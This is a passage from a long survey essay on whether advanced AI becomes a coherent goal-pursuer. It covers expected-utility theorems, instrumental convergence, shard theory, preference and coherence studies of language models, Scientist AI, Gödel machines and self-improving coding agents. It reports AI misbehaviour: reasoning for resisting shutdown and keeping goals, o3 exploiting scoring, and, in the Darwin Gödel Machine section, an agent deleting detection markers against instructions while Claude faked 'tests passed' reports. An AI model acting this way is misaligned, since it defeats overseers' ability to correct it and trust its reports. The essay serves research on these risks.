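They proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if someone can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One way to find the numbers is to give the best outcome 100 and the worst 0. If the agent finds a third outcome exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome gets 70. No such numbers exist for the flour program, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

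The theorem is about which options an agent chooses, whether or not the agent calculates anything. A machine that ran entirely on habits could satisfy all four axioms if its habits happened to be consistent with one another, but this leaves open whether anything would make them consistent.

### From consistent preferences to shared aims

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that a superintelligent chess program built only to play good chess would have reasons to improve itself, to restate its goal as a utility function, to defend that function and itself, and eventually to acquire resources and power. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

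Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012 with two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't predict which ones people will build.

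According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If a machine counts a million grains a day and its owners plan to switch it off tomorrow, staying on for ten more days would let it count ten million more. It needs no fear of death to see the advantage. Each of these aims depends on the agent being consistent in some way:

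| Intermediate aim | Why it helps | What the agent must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The agent can go on working for its goal | It has a goal about the future, and that goal governs what it does now |
| Keeping its final goal | Its future self will work for the same thing | It judges changes to itself by its present goal |
| Acquiring resources | More plans become possible | It wants more than it can get with what it has, and no other habit or value outweighs this |
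| Becoming an expected-utility maximiser | It stops losing to money pumps | It minds the losses more than the cost and risk of changing |

A machine whose goal is to count the sand in today's delivery has little reason to stay switched on next week. Neither does a machine that starts the morning with the goal of counting sand but loses that goal by the afternoon. Bostrom also described cases in which a perfectly consistent agent would change its final goal. For example, it might verifiably adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trade with it.

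Armstrong and colleagues divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain. The strong claim needs further assumptions, and they tested it against people. Some people do seek power and work hard to become more rational, but many turn down high-powered careers, and hardly anyone maximises expected utility. Anyone who holds the strong claim must therefore believe either that most superintelligent machines would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that ordinary people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Either may be true, but Omohundro's paper gave no evidence for either possibility.

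### Whether an inconsistent agent has to lose

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the more basic difficulty that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if the highest utility goes to histories in which it twitches at every moment. Even the flour program could be maximising something. A child who pays £3 for a carousel ride also ends up where she started with £3 less, and nobody thinks she is irrational, because she wanted the ride. Armstrong and colleagues had made the same point in 2014, writing that calling an agent an expected-utility maximiser is, in the abstract, uninformative.

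Defenders of the coherence argument reply that they are interested in agents that want things such as money, computing power or a finished building, and that going round in circles is plainly a waste for these agents. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, which is that a machine would care about the state of the world instead of its own twitching. The axioms don't establish this, so it needs separate support. Shah still thought people might well build machines that pursue goals, because such machines are useful, and he did not conclude that advanced AI would be safe.

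In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems people cite do not show that inconsistent agents must lose anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows only that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Showing that breaking an axiom leads to losses requires a separate argument for each axiom, and Thornley thought the argument for completeness fails.

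A machine might be unable to rank two jobs, A and B, because they are good in such different ways. It might also be unable to rank B against A−, which is job A with £100 less pay. This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because if B were exactly as good as both A and A−, then A and A− would be equally good, and the machine prefers A. Such a machine might swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up £100 worse off for nothing. It can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A−, even though its preferences are still incomplete and no utility function describes them.

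One reply is that the rule gradually fills the gap. After leaving A, the machine behaves as if it preferred B to A−, so the more choices it makes, the more it resembles an agent with complete preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell also argued in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences could often do better by its own standards if it settled in advance how to trade its unranked options against each other. These are reasons a machine might close its gaps, but they don't prove that it must. Thornley has proposed training machines to have such gaps, so that they have no preference about whether people switch them off sooner or later.

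A simple rule can also protect an agent that breaks transitivity. If the flour program never returns to a mill it has left, it pays at most £2 and then stops, even though its preferences are still circular. Armstrong and colleagues accepted, as Thornley would not, that an agent that is not a maximiser can in theory be exploited, but they doubted that it would happen often enough to matter. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly. Becoming a maximiser is also risky, because a maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out. A machine that didn't fully understand its own values might reasonably refuse to fix them permanently. The pressure to become consistent would be strongest where many competitors were looking for weaknesses to exploit.

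Inconsistent agents could still be harmful. Large companies have departments that work against each other, yet they still acquire resources and resist being closed down. The objections show only that no theorem guarantees a machine made of heuristics will become a single-minded maximiser.

### Goertzel's objections and shard theory

Ben Goertzel, who had disputed the value of ideal reasoning for limited minds in 2012, later reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015). He agreed that superintelligence was possible and might follow soon after human-level machines, but complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often treated arguments that a catastrophe was possible as if they showed it was likely. He also thought they had mistaken a danger of reward-maximising machines for a danger of AI in general. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's picture of "open-ended intelligence",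 in which a mind organises itself and outgrows its earlier aims as it interacts with a changing world.

His complaint about likelihood is fair and matches the distinction between the weak and strong versions of Omohundro's thesis. But open-ended intelligence is less reassuring than he suggests, because a mind that outgrows its aims might also outgrow its concern for people. Developers also now train their most capable models with rewards, so a problem confined to that method would still affect existing systems.

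However, training a machine with rewards need not make reward its goal. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued this in 2022 as part of their shard theory. In their account, a reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these become "shards", drives that are active only in some contexts. For example, a delivery robot trained with a reward for each parcel it hands over may learn to head for numbered doors, keep off wet floors and wait when a person is in the way. None of these drives is aimed at a high delivery count, so the robot would probably ignore the computer that keeps the count if it came across it.

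A small experiment fits this picture. Turner and others studied a neural network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, depending partly on how close the cheese was. It seemed to have two competing drives.

Shard theory is close to Loosemore's idea of a mind governed by many weak constraints, and it has the same weakness, which is that the drives may not stay separate. Turner and Pope themselves expected that drives able to plan would bargain, and a settled bargain can look a lot like a utility function. A habit of gathering resources might also be a shard, since it would have helped in many kinds of training task. In experiments on early versions of o3, the model's honesty came to depend more and more on what it believed the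 grader wanted, which suggests that some training does produce something closer to a wish for reward.

### Twenty-three models choose between outcomes

Researchers can also look for consistent preferences in existing models. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question several times with the outcomes in both orders, then fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome an average utility and a spread around it.

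More capable models had more consistent preferences. The researchers looked for circles like the flour program's among sets of three outcomes. Two of the eight possible patterns of preference are circles, so a model that answered at random would produce one 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to matching the gambles' expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

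Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. The evidence for Omohundro's drives was mixed. Larger models were more averse to outcomes in which their own values changed greatly, which fits the aim of keeping one's final goal. But they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, and they did not favor other kinds of power more than smaller models did.

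Critics have questioned whether these are preferences. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the values models express in surveys can change greatly when the questions are presented slightly differently. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with one such effect by averaging each model's answers over both orders of the options. A model that always answers "A" then counts as having no preference, which seems right, but the averaging also hides how much its individual answers depend on the order, which is irrelevant. The models also had no way to answer that two options were equally good. Someone forced to choose a thousand times between saving a Japanese person and an American might show a slight leaning that she would never act on.

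These objections are strongest against particular findings, such as the exchange rate for lives. They don't easily explain why circular preferences became so much rarer in larger models. The models may have learned to answer as one sensible person would. That would be a kind of consistency, but it wouldn't show whether the same ranking guides them in long tasks.

### The "hot mess" theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, expects the opposite trend. In 2023 he proposed that as things become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes more of a "hot mess", harder to explain by any single goal. To test this, he asked one group of people to rank animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by how coherent their behaviour was. In every category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

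This is weak evidence because it measures impressions, and people know far more about a famous politician's contradictions than about an ant's. An ant may also look single-minded only because it can do so few things. In 2026 Sohl-Dickstein and others tried a more direct test.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much the answers differ from their average. If the right answer is 100, a model that always answers 90 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because its answers average 100. They call the share of error that comes from variance the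 model's "error-incoherence". A more accurate model can have higher error-incoherence. If a new version cuts the squared bias from 90 to 4 but the variance only from 10 to 6, its total error falls from 100 to 10 while its error-incoherence rises from 10% to 60%.

Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance between attempts. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were less consistent with one another, though about as accurate as the others.

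Model size had a less uniform effect. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, they were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

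Averaging several answers reduces the problem. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so the average of 32 answers had about a thirty-second of the variance of a single answer. Hägele and colleagues note that a machine acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo its actions. They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

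That forecast goes further than the experiments. Every task had a correct answer, and the researchers say there was no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted, so the experiments did not test the case that worries Bostrom. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. The task on which o3 planned to exploit METR's scoring in most runs may be an example, since that fault is fairly consistent.

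### Why the two measures disagree

Mazeika and colleagues found more consistency in larger models, and Hägele and colleagues often found less, but they measured different things. If a model prefers one outcome to another in 70% of its answers, the utilities fitted by Mazeika and colleagues count as correct as long as they rank the preferred outcome higher. The other 30% contributes to the spread of those utilities. Hägele and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement between attempts directly.

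The tasks also differed in length. Choosing between two short descriptions takes a one-letter answer, while repairing a program can take dozens of steps, and small errors at each step can add up. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models became more consistent on easy questions, so their results don't contradict the finding about short choices. A system could have stable preferences and still act inconsistently over a long task.

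For the aims that Omohundro and Bostrom described, pursuing the same goal over long stretches matters more than having a tidy ranking of preferences. A machine gains little from acquiring computing power if it soon stops pursuing the goal the power was meant to serve. However, a system's behavior can vary between attempts without its goal drifting during any one of them. A chess program that plays a different opening every game, and sometimes loses, is still trying to win each time. A test could settle the matter by giving models long tasks with a chance to pursue some unintended goal, disturbing them halfway, and recording whether they return to that goal.

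The models in both studies are also well behind today's best. Hägele and colleagues note that only a tiny fraction of possible systems reliably optimise one fixed quantity, so a language model has to be trained to do so. But customers pay for agents that can finish long jobs without getting sidetracked, and companies train models to do this.

### Scientist AI

If goals come from training, developers could try to train a system that has none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would keep the probabilistic inference of an ideal Bayesian agent but have no utilities. People could use it to speed up research, check the actions of less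 trustworthy AI agents, and help design safer superintelligent systems.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on what a system can do, whether it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. They want to make Scientist AI as intelligent as possible while restricting what it can do and removing its preferences.

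One is a change to the training data. If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them would become more likely to repeat the claim. LawZero would convert each page into a statement that a certain source made the claim on a certain date. That statement is true, and the system has to infer what best explains it, which might be that the Earth is flat or that some people are mistaken. Similarly, a threat or a plea in the data becomes evidence about the person who wrote it rather than an example to imitate.

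The other is that nothing in training depends on what happens after the system gives an answer. Developers must not reward it for good results, or choose between versions of it by their effects on the world. This is hard to ensure because predictions can change what they predict. Suppose a bank will probably survive if the system announces a 5% chance of failure, but an announcement of 90% would start a panic and make failure 90% likely. Either forecast would be accurate, and a system rewarded for accuracy after the event might learn to prefer whichever made the future easier to predict. LawZero would instead ask the system how likely failure would be if it announced 5%, and how likely if it announced 90%. Each question has one right answer, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers remains an open problem.

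Somebody must still decide which forecast to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the design moves this choice from the predictor to the surrounding program, or scaffold, which is supposed to follow rules that people have written in advance and can inspect.

The most detailed case for the design's safety came in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider all the predictors that training might produce and group them by how well they fit the training objective. They then prove an upper limit:

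chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to mislead people through coordinated underestimates of the risk on many related questions. If a plot needed 30 wrong answers and each had an independent 50% chance of being wrong, all 30 would be wrong about once in a billion times. But a neural network's answers are not independent. Training builds concepts that apply to many questions, so one faulty concept, such as a blind spot about a kind of poison, could produce all 30 errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that training has no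 reason to favour dangerous errors, since nothing rewards the system for their effects. That is plausible, but they assume the limit on C and do not measure it. Their guarantee also covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not honest mistakes or misuse, and they measure danger by what the available data imply, which may differ from the truth.

Critics on LessWrong have doubted that a machine without goals would stay safe in use. According to *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, someone who asks how to cure cancer could receive a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. LawZero's response is a guardrail, in which the system estimates the harm that releasing its answer might do. If the chance of harm is 1% when the system stays silent and 5% when it answers, answering makes harm about five times as likely, and the scaffold could withhold the answer. The guardrail will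 catch dangerous steps only if the system recognises them as dangerous.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a reader objected that the differences between Scientist AI and ordinary reward training no longer hold at high levels of ability, so Scientist AI has no fundamental advantage. Another replied that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more its signal depends on outcomes. This comparison seems right and would have some value even if the formal guarantee failed.

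Nobody has yet shown that the design works in practice. The July paper contains no trained system, and it sets requirements for converting the data but does not give a finished method. Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that he wanted more computing power and engineers to build a convincing demonstration. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions.

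Wiblin raised the objection that people want agents. Bengio answered that people could turn the predictor into one by asking for the probability that an action will both achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal, then using the answers to choose actions. The goals would then be explicit, which is better than having goals that nobody wrote. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action will also tend to find the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly rates one in 100,000 harmful actions as safe, a search through a million harmful actions will find about ten such errors. Bengio said that a modified form of training could give the agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor, but the July paper does not cover the safety of such agents.

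## Self-modification: proof or trial

The strongest special reason to expect a superintelligence to use logic is that mistakes in self-modification can compound. If a machine misjudges a change to the code it uses to make decisions, every later version may inherit the fault and use the faulty code to choose the next change. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the machine doesn't notice. The chance of avoiding such a fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, over 100 rewrites, and about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000 rewrites. Valid deduction doesn't become less reliable in this way, because a conclusion a thousand steps from true premises is as certain as one that follows immediately. So a machine that changed itself only after proving that the change was good might be able to rewrite itself any number of times.

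### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that works this way. One part of its program deals with the outside world, and can be any ordinary learning program. The other part searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe the computer's hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and a utility function that counts computing time as a cost. The machine then works like this:

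1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can only add axioms, apply rules of inference and record what is in the machine's memory, so they cannot write an invalid proof.
2. One of these programs also writes a candidate rewrite, which may replace any part of the machine's code.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that making the rewrite at a certain time has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
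4. If it does, and that time has not passed, the machine makes the rewrite. The new code may include a different proof searcher.

The machine's axioms include the rules of probability, so it only has to prove that a rewrite's expected outcome is good, not that the rewrite will turn out well.

By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, making a rewrite that passes this test is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. Rewrite A would double its earnings but delete the proof searcher, so it is worth 2,000 points. If the searcher would need another 10 hours to find a rewrite that triples the earnings, continuing to search is worth 10 + 990 × 3 = 2,980 points. The target theorem for A is then false, so a machine with true axioms will never prove it.

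The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. To prove that a rewrite is better than waiting, the machine has to prove a limit on what its own search could achieve later, which may be very hard. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, but argued that people could not do much in such cases either. In fact, people often adopt improvements without proof. For example, doctors began washing their hands because fewer patients died when they did.

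The initial search is also extremely slow because it gives longer proof-writing programs much less time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1/10²⁰ of the total. Schmidhuber's guarantee about the speed of the search ignores this factor because it is constant. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof to justify the switch.

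A Gödel machine may change its utility function only if the change counts as an improvement under the old one. This rule fits Bostrom's argument that an intelligent agent would usually keep its final goal, but it protects bad goals as well as good ones. Schmidhuber noted that a machine that gained the most reward by stimulating its own pleasure centre as fast as possible might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

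### Löb's theorem

A machine that relies on proofs also has trouble trusting proofs that it has not seen yet. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. Here "provable" means provable in that same system. The statement "if P is provable, then P" sounds harmless, but suppose that P is "0 = 1". A system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. The proof of Löb's theorem goes like this:

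1. Suppose that the system proves "if P is provable, then P".
2. Using a method of Gödel's, write a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P".
3. From a proof of L, the system could prove "L is provable", and this together with L gives P. The system can follow this argument itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
4. Combining this with line 1, it proves "if L is provable, then P". But that is L, so it has proved L.
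5. It can therefore prove "L is provable", which together with L gives P.

Suppose a machine that controls a dam opens a gate only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the valley below will not flood. It is due to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, but it can't predict which gates the successor will open. It can prove that if the successor opens gate 7, then T proves that opening gate 7 is safe. To approve the successor, it must also prove that "if T proves that opening gate 7 is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T proves that opening gate 7 is safe. The first machine would therefore have to do its successor's work in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a faster one.

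The Gödel machine has a similar problem. Finding proofs sooner is useful only if their conclusions are true, and the machine can't use its axioms to prove in general that whatever they prove is true. This is an obstacle to proving that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile, which Schmidhuber thought might be easy.

### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the "Löbian obstacle". Their draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), studies agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. It calls them "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor. The paper presents ways around the obstacle, but each has a drawback.

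One way to let a machine approve its successor is to give each generation weaker axioms than the last. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but the tenth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another. Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays this, and each generation can still prove less than the one before, although the aim was to build better machines.

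Another method, called parametric polymorphism, replaces the system's number with an unspecified number, κ. Each machine trusts its successor's proofs at level κ − 1, whatever κ is, so every generation can use the same program. However, the machine can prove only that its plan will work for a limited number of steps, and it cannot determine how many.

A machine can also trust its successors too much. In 2013 Yudkowsky described a machine whose only goal is for a button to be pressed on some day. On Monday it proves that Tuesday's version will make sure of this, so it does nothing. Tuesday's version relies on Wednesday's in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. This cannot happen with weakening axioms, because the last machine has no successor to rely on.

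Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle either. Andrew Critch has shown that a version of Löb's theorem holds for machines that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. The proof of P may be longer than the proof of "if P is provable, then P", and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists how much longer it can be as an open problem. It is therefore unknown how long the proofs must be before a real machine meets the obstacle.

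A machine could avoid the obstacle by reasoning with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and logical induction later provided a reasoner that learns to trust most of its own future beliefs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the first result, the agent chooses in advance a complete policy that specifies what it will do after every possible observation. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewrite. If only outward behaviour affects utility, the agent has no reason to prefer the rewrite. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent can work out all its decisions in advance.

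Their second result is about an agent that chooses each action when it needs to. Such an agent may coordinate badly with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or a red button, then forgets what it pressed and has to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If at each choice it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4, and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It presses red both times and gets $5, when it could have got $10 by rewriting itself to press green. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption, and admit that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". Both results also show only that an agent has no reason to change its rules, whereas a self-improving machine needs to recognise when a change would be an improvement.

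*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. A real system would probably have to accept something like this. But each generation may then add a small error, which the demand for proof was meant to prevent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing, because they thought it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help one language model and confuse another. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model connected to a short Python program that lets it run commands and edit files. The system rewrites the program but never changes the model's weights. In the main experiment the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet,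 and the test was SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Each round went like this:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of agents. It favoured high scores and agents with few working offspring, but every agent had some chance.
2. The parent analysed records of its own test results, proposed one new feature, and added it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tested the new agent on 10 tasks. If the agent could still edit code, it got another 50, and the most promising agents got 140 more.
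4. The system added every agent that could still edit code to the archive, even if its score was lower than its parent's.

The researchers ran this for 80 rounds and did the same with Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages. The table shows the share of tasks the agents solved.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used to choose agents | 14.0% | 38.0% |
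| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The gap between 38.0% and 30.7% probably comes from choosing the winner by its score on only 50 tasks, which favours agents that were lucky on those tasks. But most of the improvement was real. Many of the new features were ordinary good ideas, such as editing part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, or making several attempts at a problem and having a model pick the best. They also helped models not used in the search, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents had become better at improving agents.

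The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. A Gödel machine could accept a temporary loss, but only with a proof that it would lead to better results later, and it is hard to imagine anyone finding such a proof for either of these agents.

In another experiment, an agent cheated. Claude sometimes wrote out the results of tools it had not run, including reports that all its tests had passed, and Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to fix this. They made the program add a marker to the record whenever a tool ran, so a marker in Claude's own text showed that it was imitating a tool's output. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by detecting and removing some of the invented results. Another scored 2 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite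 instructions to leave the markers alone, so the test could no longer detect invented results. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and cheating was more common when the code was visible. Lenat had dealt with a similar problem in Eurisko by moving part of the code out of the program's reach.

### Later systems

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for turning test results into proposals, and the agents could not change it. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at its task gets better at modifying itself. That is plausible for coding, but an agent that learns to write better poems may be no better at editing its own program. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore made the improvement procedure editable too. The system improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and did about as well on Polyglot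 as the original. The procedure it developed on papers and robots also helped it produce better graders for olympiad mathematics. Among other things, the system had given itself a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. But the language models and the tests remained fixed, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the system's progress speeds up as it improves.

Other successors change different parts of the process. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves how it explores by replaying records of earlier discoveries but leaves the underlying coding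 agent unchanged.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes something between proof and trial. Its system accepts a change only if it passes a statistical test, and all the tests share a fixed error budget. For example, a designer could allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first change, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the allowance for each later one. The total chance of ever accepting a bad change would then stay below 5%, however many changes the system made. However, each change would need stronger evidence than the last, and the guarantee covers only what the tests measure. The base model also stays fixed, so the system can only select among things the model can already do.

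### False axioms and missing tests

An ideal gatekeeper would accept every real improvement and nothing else. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program can do this for all possible changes and always reach a decision. Their proof uses a candidate that runs the gatekeeper on itself, then fails at its task if accepted and succeeds if rejected, so either decision is wrong. A gatekeeper that requires proof from a sound system never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Moser and colleagues note that useful gatekeepers are still possible in restricted settings, and that their theorem does not apply to one that consults a person.

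If each test has a time limit and there are only finitely many candidates, a program can check them all and reliably find one with a higher test score if there is one. But even if the score rises every time, the system may be getting worse. Suppose that a program can solve six tasks, but all of them too slowly for the test. Each new version does one more task quickly and loses the ability to do another:

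| Version | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too slowly | Test score | Tasks solved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After one change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gatekeeper approves all three changes, although the program ends up solving half as many tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal this loss, though other losses would need other tests. Even a perfect record on 200 randomly chosen tasks shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on tasks of that kind is below about 1.5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would require about three million tests without a failure.

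Proof avoids this problem, but it depends on the axioms. Suppose the machine has an axiom that a computer's memory never changes unless a program changes it. The machine can then prove that deleting its error-checking code saves time and does no harm. But real memory chips occasionally flip a bit by themselves, and the new version has no protection against this. Schmidhuber knew that hardware makes errors and suggested giving the machine axioms about their probabilities, but someone would still have to get those probabilities right. Every later version may inherit a false axiom, just as it may inherit faulty code. A few weeks of testing on a real computer might have exposed the mistake.

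Proof is also hard to apply to systems built around language models, because nobody can write a formula for "writes better software". Researchers have to try a change to find out whether it makes such a system more useful. They also still choose the research goals, which the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) identifies as the bottleneck that keeps people involved. Proof is more promising for narrow properties that can be stated exactly, for example that a new version of an agent cannot alter the code that records which tools it has run. Enforcing a rule of that kind would have stopped the agent that deleted its markers.

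## What is found inside present language models

Reading a language model's code doesn't reveal how it reasons, because nobody wrote the rules by which it reaches its answers. The code multiplies and adds numbers, using billions of unlabelled weights set during training. To learn whether a model adds, plans or infers by anything like an exact method, researchers have to trace what happens inside it, usually one prompt at a time.

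### Tracing a computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then changes in turn. The last layer gives every possible next token a probability. A single artificial neuron in these layers usually responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons separately explains little.

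Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For each prompt, they graphed which features strengthened which others as the model produced its answer, then tested the graph by changing those features in the original model.

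For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so a memorised association contributed alongside the two-step inference.

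The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and their published examples come from those successes. The second network imitates the language model imperfectly and leaves out what causes attention, the process that decides which earlier words the model draws information from. Tracing can therefore show that a mechanism exists and affects the answer, but it can't rule out that something else contributed.

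### How networks add

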